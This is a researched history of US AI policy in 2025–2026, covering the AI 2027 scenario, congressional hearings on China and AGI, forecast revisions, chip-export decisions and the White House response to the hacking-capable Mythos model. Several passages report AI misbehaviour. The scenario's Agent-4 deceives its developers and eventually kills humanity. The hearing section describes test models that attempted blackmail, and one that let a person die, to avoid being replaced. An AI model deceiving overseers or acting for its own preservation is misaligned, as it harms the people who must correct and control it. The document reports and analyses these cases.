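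*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of ways the world might handle advanced AI, treats threatened sabotage as a possible default and adds that the threat alone might make countries police themselves. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data center is training an ordinary chatbot or automating AI research. Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a lab that blames a bad training run on a software bug won't know it has been warned. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address these problems by asking for inspections and openly stated limits.

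A deeper difficulty is that the deterrent works only if Chinese and American leaders expect superintelligence soon enough to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but in March 2025 there was little public sign that either government thought so.

### The scenario and its two endings

The AI Futures Project published the third document, *AI 2027*, on April 3. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. *AI 2027* introduces its team partly by their forecasting records. Eli Lifland ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and Kokotajlo had predicted sweeping chip controls more than a year before ChatGPT. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI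 2027*, advised policymakers of both parties. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

Kokotajlo explained the *AI 2027* scenario to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025), published on May 15. In the scenario, AI companies first build agents that, like remote employees, take a task away and come back when it is done. In early 2027 these agents become good enough to replace software engineers. That speeds up AI research, and the next agents take over the research itself. A forum summary of *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at tenfold by mid-2027, the same figure that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. Superintelligence follows within a year.

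The leading company in the story, the fictional OpenBrain, is several months ahead of its Chinese competitor and has more chips. Early in 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and from then on the White House considers the Chinese program in every decision.

OpenBrain grades its AI researchers on how impressive their results look and adds some training in honesty. Since nobody can read the systems' goals directly, this teaches them to appear honest. In the third quarter of 2027, staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them. The story then splits:

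- In the "race" ending, OpenBrain applies a quick fix and carries on, because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the government puts that successor to work across the economy and the military. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people and kills them.
- In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The government gives it the computing power of its American competitors, which keeps it ahead of China while it does so. People survive and grow rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history.

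Even the better ending of "AI 2027" depends on an American lead. In the scenario, that lead buys time for safety, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner had argued it would. Kokotajlo called the scenario "a forecast" but "not a recommendation" and said that events like these would be bad for humanity.

### How the authors chose 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade, the same phrase Aschenbrenner had used about AGI by 2027. The title suggests more confidence in the year than the group had. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true. By May 2025 Kokotajlo's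 guess was closer to 2028, and the group afterward moved its dates later still, then earlier again in 2026.

In supplements to the story, the forecasters estimated the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in two ways. One method extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of research engineering tests and added time for the abilities those tests leave out. For each step from there to superintelligence, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take and divided by the speed-up from AI help. They also ran war games in which players acted as governments and companies.

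The first method drew the sharpest technical criticism. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" objected to a version of the trend in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, AI could complete tasks of any length after 40 months, almost regardless of how capable it was at the start. The forecasters expected some speeding up because a worker who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. But the 10% figure was a judgment, and it was a major reason for the early date. They gave this curve only part of the weight in their forecast, alongside steady doubling.

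Douthat accepted that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber quickly, but guessed that it would take five to ten years to find the land, build the supply chains and fill factories with such robots. Kokotajlo thought it would go substantially faster, because governments afraid of China would set up special economic zones with no red tape. On his account, the speed of the later part of the story depends on politics as well as technology, and much of it slows down if officials don't feel that they are in a race.

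### Vance's answer

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome a few days later, when both were there for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). Vance said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had "actually read the paper". Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read the scenario.

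Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He added that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Some people who worry about AI safety took this as proof that the scenario had failed. It mostly describes a contest between an American company and a Chinese one, so a reader new to the subject could easily conclude that the danger is losing that contest. In their view, officials offered a choice between pausing and beating China will always choose beating China.

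Others were encouraged. Washington had talked about beating China in new technologies for years before "AI 2027" appeared, and Vance, who had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February, was now unwilling to rule out a pause. His objection was also reasonable. Matheny had told senators in 2023 that a verifiable international pause would be nearly impossible, and nobody had solved that problem since.

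The second reading fits Vance's words better, because he treated the pause as an open question that depended on China. But Douthat had asked about AI escaping human control, and Vance answered with a fear of Chinese control, much as Kuiken had when Axios asked him about AGI. Policy did not change that spring. Two weeks after the interview came out, Lutnick gave CAISI its new list of duties, which did not include loss of control.

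### Conferences and briefings

Some researchers had deliberately stayed away from Washington. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had helped launch its Joint AI Center, recalled that people in the field used to think telling officials about AGI was dangerous because it might speed up the race. He said this on May 31, 2025, at a two-day conference in Washington meant to bring researchers and policymakers together. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, organized it with RAND and two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), puts attendance at more than 150 researchers, technical experts and policymakers. The speakers included Helen Toner; Saif Khan, whose early papers had made the case for chip controls; and Representative Bill Foster,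 who wanted chips to report their location.

Beall (2025) told the audience in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the country had "perhaps" three years, or 1,000 days, before AGI forced a decision, which would be late February 2028. The press release omitted the "perhaps" and attributed a "critical 1,000-day window" to speakers in general.

Later in the year FAR.AI held a one-day workshop in Washington with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism to teach reporters about AGI. Toner explained why experts disagree about timelines. Ben Buchanan exchanged views with Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

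Besides lectures, RAND ran "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants had to respond to an imagined AI crisis at a meeting led by a mock national security adviser (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Such exercises let officials practice for AGI without having to say when, or whether, they expect it.

Private meetings leave few records, but some came up in public that June. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at a hearing that Jack Clark of Anthropic had told him at an earlier meeting about giving his own diary to the company's model and asking it what he had left out. Representative Neal Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again" and asked about an item in his newsletter.

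### The hearing of June 25

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held that hearing, subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened by announcing "a new Cold War". Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, then played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army". He promised a bill that would require AGI to share human values and obey the law.

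Clark gave the committee a date, and it became firmer as the morning went on:

| Clark speaking | When powerful AI comes |
|---|---|
| In his opening statement | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| To Darin LaHood | "End of 2026 is when we expect" it |
| To Seth Moulton | "single-digit years" |
| To Ro Khanna | "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

Anthropic had made the same change from "could" to "will" in writing in March. The date was also hard to reconcile with some of Clark's advice. When Khanna asked whether the law should require outside testing for high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early to decide, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That order is sensible for most technologies, but on Clark's timeline Congress would have begun debating a requirement about six months before the technology arrived.

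Beall, who by then represented a lobbying group called the AI Policy Network, told members that the country was in two races. In the first, the United States and China were competing for commercial, military and political advantage, using AI as a tool. The second was the race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people could lose control of such a system no matter who built it. He referred to a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might come sooner than anyone was ready for. Schmidt had been using the same phrase that spring.

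The two races call for different policies, because moving faster helps in the first and may be fatal in the second. At the conference in May, Beall said that the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived", and called for a treaty and for plans to nationalize the labs if necessary. He did not mention nationalization in his spoken testimony 25 days later. He promised members a plan for "American victory", asked for classified testing of loss of control, and suggested a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

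Members were more interested in experiments than in dates. Clark had described the test from Amodei's June op-ed, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. Dunn found this disturbing and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies publish such research, and nobody would hear about the same behavior in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. He said "I am not sure I feel a lot better" after Clark told him that Anthropic would need about a month to check a single model for that.

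Krishnamoorthi brought up a newer experiment, in which an AI called Alex could prevent its own replacement by letting a man called Kyle die. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark first talked about extreme "edge-case scenarios," but when Krishnamoorthi pressed him, he answered, "Correct."

These were tests of American models, but the conversation kept returning to China, often within one sentence:

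| Speaker | Words | How the sentence connects the two fears |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | China wants to "dominate AGI, which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us" | The rogue AI of the film becomes an instrument of Beijing |
| Clark, on the blackmail test | "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China" | An American model's behavior becomes a reason to fear Chinese ones |
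| Clark, on AI that designs its successor | Work on safety, "or else, you will lose the race" | Safety becomes a way to win |
| Beall | A crisis if any nation builds superintelligence, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC" | The danger is general, but worse if China gets there first |
| Nathaniel Moran | How to "harness automated AI research and development" while denying it to China | The riskiest step becomes a prize |
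| Jill Tokuda | Whether "authoritarian states like China or Russia may lose control" | A Chinese accident could hurt everyone |

The two fears are partly connected, because a Chinese system that escaped its makers would endanger Americans too, and they would have little warning. But an American lead would not by itself keep an American system under control, and the examples that had alarmed the members came from an American lab. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He concluded, "We have got to win," and asked about the location of data centers. Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, but he did not raise the possibility that nobody would control it.

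Moran's exchange with Beall shows how easily the meaning could change. Moran asked for the red line that the United States must not let China cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AI can build its own successors, a line that applied to any country. Moran "absolutely" agreed, compared the moment to America's rise as a superpower, and said, "We have to win this race."

The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The blogger thezvi quoted him in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and agreed that members had asked some excellent questions, but thought most of the talk assumed that winning was what mattered. He was hardest on Clark, accusing him of reassuring Congress while knowing that the situation was worse. Clark had reason to be careful, because Ashley Hinson had just asked him about conflicts of interest, noting that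 some of Anthropic's staff came from Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company's "simple goal" was to win the race and make technology that people could rely on.

Tokuda came closest to addressing Beall's second race. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could leave the world facing an AI that nobody controlled. Her five minutes were up, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

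## July 2025–March 2026: The White House dismisses the forecasts

Four weeks after the House hearing on China and AGI, the White House published a plan for winning the AI race that never mentions AGI. Over the next few months, President Trump's AI advisers argued that people who expected AGI soon had been wrong. They still thought the race was urgent, but described it as a contest over markets, technical standards and electricity, all of which would matter regardless of when AGI arrived.

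### The Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" and had to win it, as it had won the space race. They expected the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country wins that kind of race by getting others to use its technology, even if it is not the first to build any particular machine.

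The plan's full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does not contain the words "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Some passages are hard to reconcile with a belief that either is close. The officials promised that AI would help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it". They also thought slow adoption by large organizations, such as those in health care, now limited the benefits of AI more than any shortage of good models did.

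Other passages could have come from someone with short timelines:

- CAISI, the government's AI testing center, was to work with developers to check frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The officials thought such risks might appear "in the near future".
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a program on understanding and controlling AI systems, because developers often could not explain why a model produced a given answer.
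- Intelligence agencies were to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.
- The government was to write standards for military data centers that could withstand the most capable foreign hackers, and help private labs protect themselves from spies, including insiders.
- The Labor Department was to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on testing for national security risks. But White House officials wanted to understand AI systems mainly so that the military could rely on them, and they did not discuss an American system escaping its developers' control. They looked for "malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI, as in CAISI's June list of duties, and valued tests of American models partly as a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

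In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to build the Genesis Mission, a platform for training AI on federal scientific data, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A year earlier, a congressional commission had made the same comparison to argue for a program to build AGI.

### Sacks, Krishnan and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Altman had raised expectations, the launch went badly, and many users preferred the old model's personality. Fortune (2025) reported that AGI, once a favorite subject in the industry, had become one that people avoided.

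Two days after the release, Sacks posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a disparaging word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of similar strength and kept overtaking one another, and the models were becoming more specialized.

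Sacks also pointed out that AI could not set its own goals and that people still had to prompt it and check its work. He therefore considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance between the state and a dominant AI company, and that competition made this harder. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took its headline from his description of this situation, which he said could change.

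Sacks's evidence counts against the idea that a take-off had already begun, but the best-known forecasters had not predicted one by August 2025. In "AI 2027", AI takes over AI research during 2027, and until then the leading company is only a few months ahead. Close competition also should not reassure people who fear losing control of AI, because a lab with rivals just behind it has little time to stop and fix a dangerous system. Sacks had a better case against the fear that a single company would end up with all the power. There is less reason for that fear if the labs are still level when AI begins to do most of the research.

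Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). Zvi, a blogger, replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within about a year. But he argued that the question that mattered for policy was whether AGI was more than a few years away, and that one disappointing model could not show that it was.

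Zvi also thought GPT-5 was much better than its reception suggested. OpenAI had released only one model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users already had most of the improvement when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. A more capable, unreleased experimental model from the company had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, in line with the recent trend. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* warned that the mistaken view of GPT-5 was having real consequences.

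Officials had a good reason to doubt the labs' dates. In March 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, Zvi put the true figure at about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that companies put to use. Amodei had not made clear whether he meant Anthropic or the whole industry, but Zvi still thought people should now give Anthropic's projections less weight.

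Kratsios said less about dates and more about the institutions built around the fear of AI. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. But he was willing to support technical testing, and at a House Science Committee (2026) hearing on the Action Plan the following January, he said CAISI could use more resources.

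Sacks increasingly argued about the motives of people who warned about AI. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Foundations had spent heavily on AI safety, but a funder's motives don't show whether a forecast is right, and AI companies, which had their own motives, were spending far more on AI. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). On that view, people who warn about AI threaten national security, regardless of their evidence.

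### The "AI 2027" dates move twice

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Krishnan as saying that "timelines keep expanding". Some critics demanded that the authors change the title or retract the scenario.

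In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. That was their mode, the single most likely year. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, was later. Newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with the new median.

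An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with smaller chances for each later year. The mode is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2030:

20% + 15% + 10% + 8% = 53%

The authors published their past medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

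| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Krishnan was right that timelines lengthened in 2025. Between April and November, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two years and Lifland pushed his back by four, partly because they had corrected their model. But Lifland had brought his date forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, so timelines had hardly expanded over the longer period. Even the later dates left the government little time. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was less than two years after the end of Trump's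 term.

A reader of Zvi's newsletter complained that every revision since publication had moved the forecast later. The objection is fair, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise now. In the next revision, however, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

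They gave two main reasons. METR's newer measurements suggested that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate, where he had previously assumed five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the bar for an automated coder. He now thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, with 80% success. With steady doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months:

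log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

The first reason is based on data, but the second is a judgment other experts might not share. The authors also cited the rapid growth of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by February, nine months after its release.

### Selling chips to China

Amodei's case for strict chip controls depended on powerful AI being only a year or two away. An official who expects AI to improve gradually over decades has less reason to worry about this year's chips, which will soon be obsolete. They may care more about whether Chinese programmers write software for Nvidia's chips or for Huawei's.

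The administration tightened the controls at first and then loosened them:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Commerce Department requires a license for Nvidia's H20, which in effect stops its sale to China |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales |
| Autumn 2025 | Trump declines to let China buy chips from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell |
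| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | Commerce begins to consider H200 licenses case by case, and limits China's purchases to half the volume sold to American customers |

The December decision was much more important than the July one. By "total processing performance", the measure behind the national caps in Biden's chip rule, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20:

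15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July that America should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Sacks warned that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. These arguments are hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which Sacks and his colleagues published about a week after the July reversal. The plan called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, and proposed checking chips' locations and closing gaps in the controls on chip-making tools.

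The sales had several causes besides disbelief in near AGI. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to trade talks over Chinese rare earths, which American manufacturers needed. Nvidia lobbied hard, and the government stood to collect part of the revenue. But if Trump's advisers had expected powerful AI by 2027, they would have given much more weight to the strongest argument against selling the chips.

Opponents replied that China would use American chips to catch up while building its own industry anyway. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale, which gave this argument some support. Opponents also noted that AI chips were scarce, so each one sold to China might be one fewer for an American company. In January 2026, Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

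Many in Congress opposed the sales for ordinary military reasons. The Senate voted in October 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but negotiators dropped this from the final defense bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

### Critics who thought Washington believed too much

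The writer Eryk Salvaggio had made the opposite complaint about Washington in March 2025, arguing that policymakers were treating AGI as imminent when most researchers did not. The main evidence was a survey that month by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most researchers doubted that current approaches would be enough to reach AGI.

That survey was about a method, not a date. Someone can believe that AGI needs new ideas and still expect those ideas soon. The investor Paul Graham, whom Zvi quotes, said people inside AI companies told him this. A better source for Salvaggio's claim is AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Very short timelines were therefore a minority view, but a 10% chance of something so consequential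 within about three years would still justify some planning.

The AI Now Institute argued that the promise of AGI was biasing debates about AI's effects on society. It wrote that companies constantly claimed AGI was "months or weeks away", which exaggerated what they told the government. Anthropic, which made the most definite forecast, gave the White House a date almost two years away. The institute's broader point was sounder, since a company that promises a technology able to solve almost any problem can more easily ask the public to accept its drawbacks.

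After Kokotajlo moved his dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the country had built its "entire national policy" on the idea of AGI. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term. His account of policy fits the Biden White House better than Trump's, because Biden's top AI adviser expected something close to AGI within a few years. Months earlier, Sacks and Krishnan had rejected the idea that AGI was near, but they still wanted more data centers, more power plants and fewer state laws.

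### What Congress kept

Congress continued to prepare for AGI. In July 2025 senators introduced a bill to create an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. According to Congress Docket's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead the committee, and the Pentagon would have to set it up by April 1, 2026. The final defense bill, published in December, dropped AGI from the committee's name, calling it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but kept AGI as part of its job, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

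The provision became law on December 18. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, write policies for adopting advanced AI, study where the technology is heading and what risks it brings, and track adversaries' progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted the provision among its successes and noted that the committee would examine timelines for AGI. The law therefore requires senior officers to study a forecast that the president's AI advisers had dismissed.

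The committee can plan for AGI but has no authority over the companies that might build it. Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and on the timeline Jack Clark gave the House in June, powerful AI could arrive before then.

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would look for signs of loss of control and advise Congress on how to oversee superintelligence. The bill did not become law, and federal testing of American models remained voluntary.

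## April–August 2026: A model's hacking ability changes White House policy

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a few dozen companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that Anthropic would not release it to the public. Within a month, White House officials were planning to review new models before release, although one of the president's senior AI advisers had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" in August 2025.

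### What Mythos could do, and who could use it

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over the computer that runs it. Mythos Preview could find such flaws on its own and write the code to exploit them. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that the model found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many of the world's servers.

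Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first, as long as attackers don't yet have an equally good model. Anthropic therefore started with companies whose software or services many people depend on. TheWrap counts about 40, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and several large banks, while Platformer counts about 50. Anthropic wanted to expand the group to 120, but the White House objected on security grounds. The objection had some basis, because Bloomberg had reported in April that unauthorized users had accessed the model through an outside vendor.

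### The briefing and the call

The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, published in May, gave the fullest early account. After a White House briefing on what the newest models could do, Vice President Vance spoke by phone to the heads of the biggest AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. He feared that attackers would use such models against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments could not defend. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were also on the call.

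News reports differ on the date. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relies on CNBC, dates a call to a week before the release and lists the heads of the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the participants. There may have been two calls. If CNBC's date is right, officials were alarmed by what they had learned in private, not by the publicity around the release.

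Bessent worried most about the banks. He called the chief executives of several of the largest, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, to Washington for a closed meeting on AI and hacking. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report, quotes the official who spoke of a "red flashing light." Officials held urgent calls around the clock for days.

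Vance had read "AI 2027" a year earlier, but policy had not changed. To act on it, he would have had to accept a trend, extend it by two years and believe a story about what came next. A flaw in Linux was easier to believe in because an engineer could test whether the attack worked. The likely victims were American towns and banks, and officials could start helping them without slowing AI down.

Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful, so officials had reason to be suspicious. But OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and also limited access to it.

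Some of the president's allies thought the response was excessive. "People are treating this like some existential threat," David Sacks said on his podcast. He did not think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defenses.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Talks had broken down early in 2026 over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified work. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. The White House considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely.

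Mythos made that difficult. In mid-April the chief information officer at the White House budget office told agencies that the office was setting up protections so they could begin using the model, the Miami Herald reported. On April 17 Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios, in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), that the dispute had been "elevated to Susie" so she could hear Amodei out. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's label, Axios reported in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

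For a while the government followed both policies. Platformer describes one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another worked to give agencies more access to them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. In June, agency technology leaders still had no clear instructions on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). In August, military contractors who had been ordered to purge Anthropic's products learned that they could ignore those orders for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

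The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, and it did not depend on when AGI would arrive. But officials worked around their own legal position to get Mythos, which shows how much they had come to value it.

### The order Trump postponed

On May 4, Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel (2026) reported in the New York Times article *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, and that officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models able to create vulnerabilities should reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The comparison alarmed people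 who wanted light regulation, because a company cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval.

The draft order was much weaker than that. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those that did would give the government up to 90 days with a model before releasing it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, two legal scholars writing for Lawfare, thought the security benefits were worth the cost but agreed that a 90-day wait was a real burden. They cite Neil Chilson, a critic of the plan, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and each review had taken the full time, the number under review at once would have been:

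(6 models ÷ 90 days) × 90 days = 6

A 30-day limit lowers the average to two. The government's existing testing center was small, so the difference mattered to the testers as well as the companies. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House canceled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

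Sacks had left his day-to-day role as White House AI adviser in March for a seat on the president's science and technology council. The Week's *AI* quotes a writer at The Verge who thought the White House had pushed him out and listed his departure among the causes of the new policy. His absence may have made it easier for Bessent and Cairncross to take charge in April. But he could still stop an order with a phone call, so his departure explains only part of the change.

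The postponement angered Wiles and Bessent, who had not known that Sacks would intervene. Bessent had already been complaining in private about slow progress. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he thought Cairncross was not moving fast enough. Bessent and Wiles pressed Trump to sign a reduced version, and he signed it on June 2.

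### What the June order says

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is mostly about defending computers. It gives agencies 30 days to begin strengthening military and civilian networks. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

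The part of the order about new models covers those with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, and the order calls these "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

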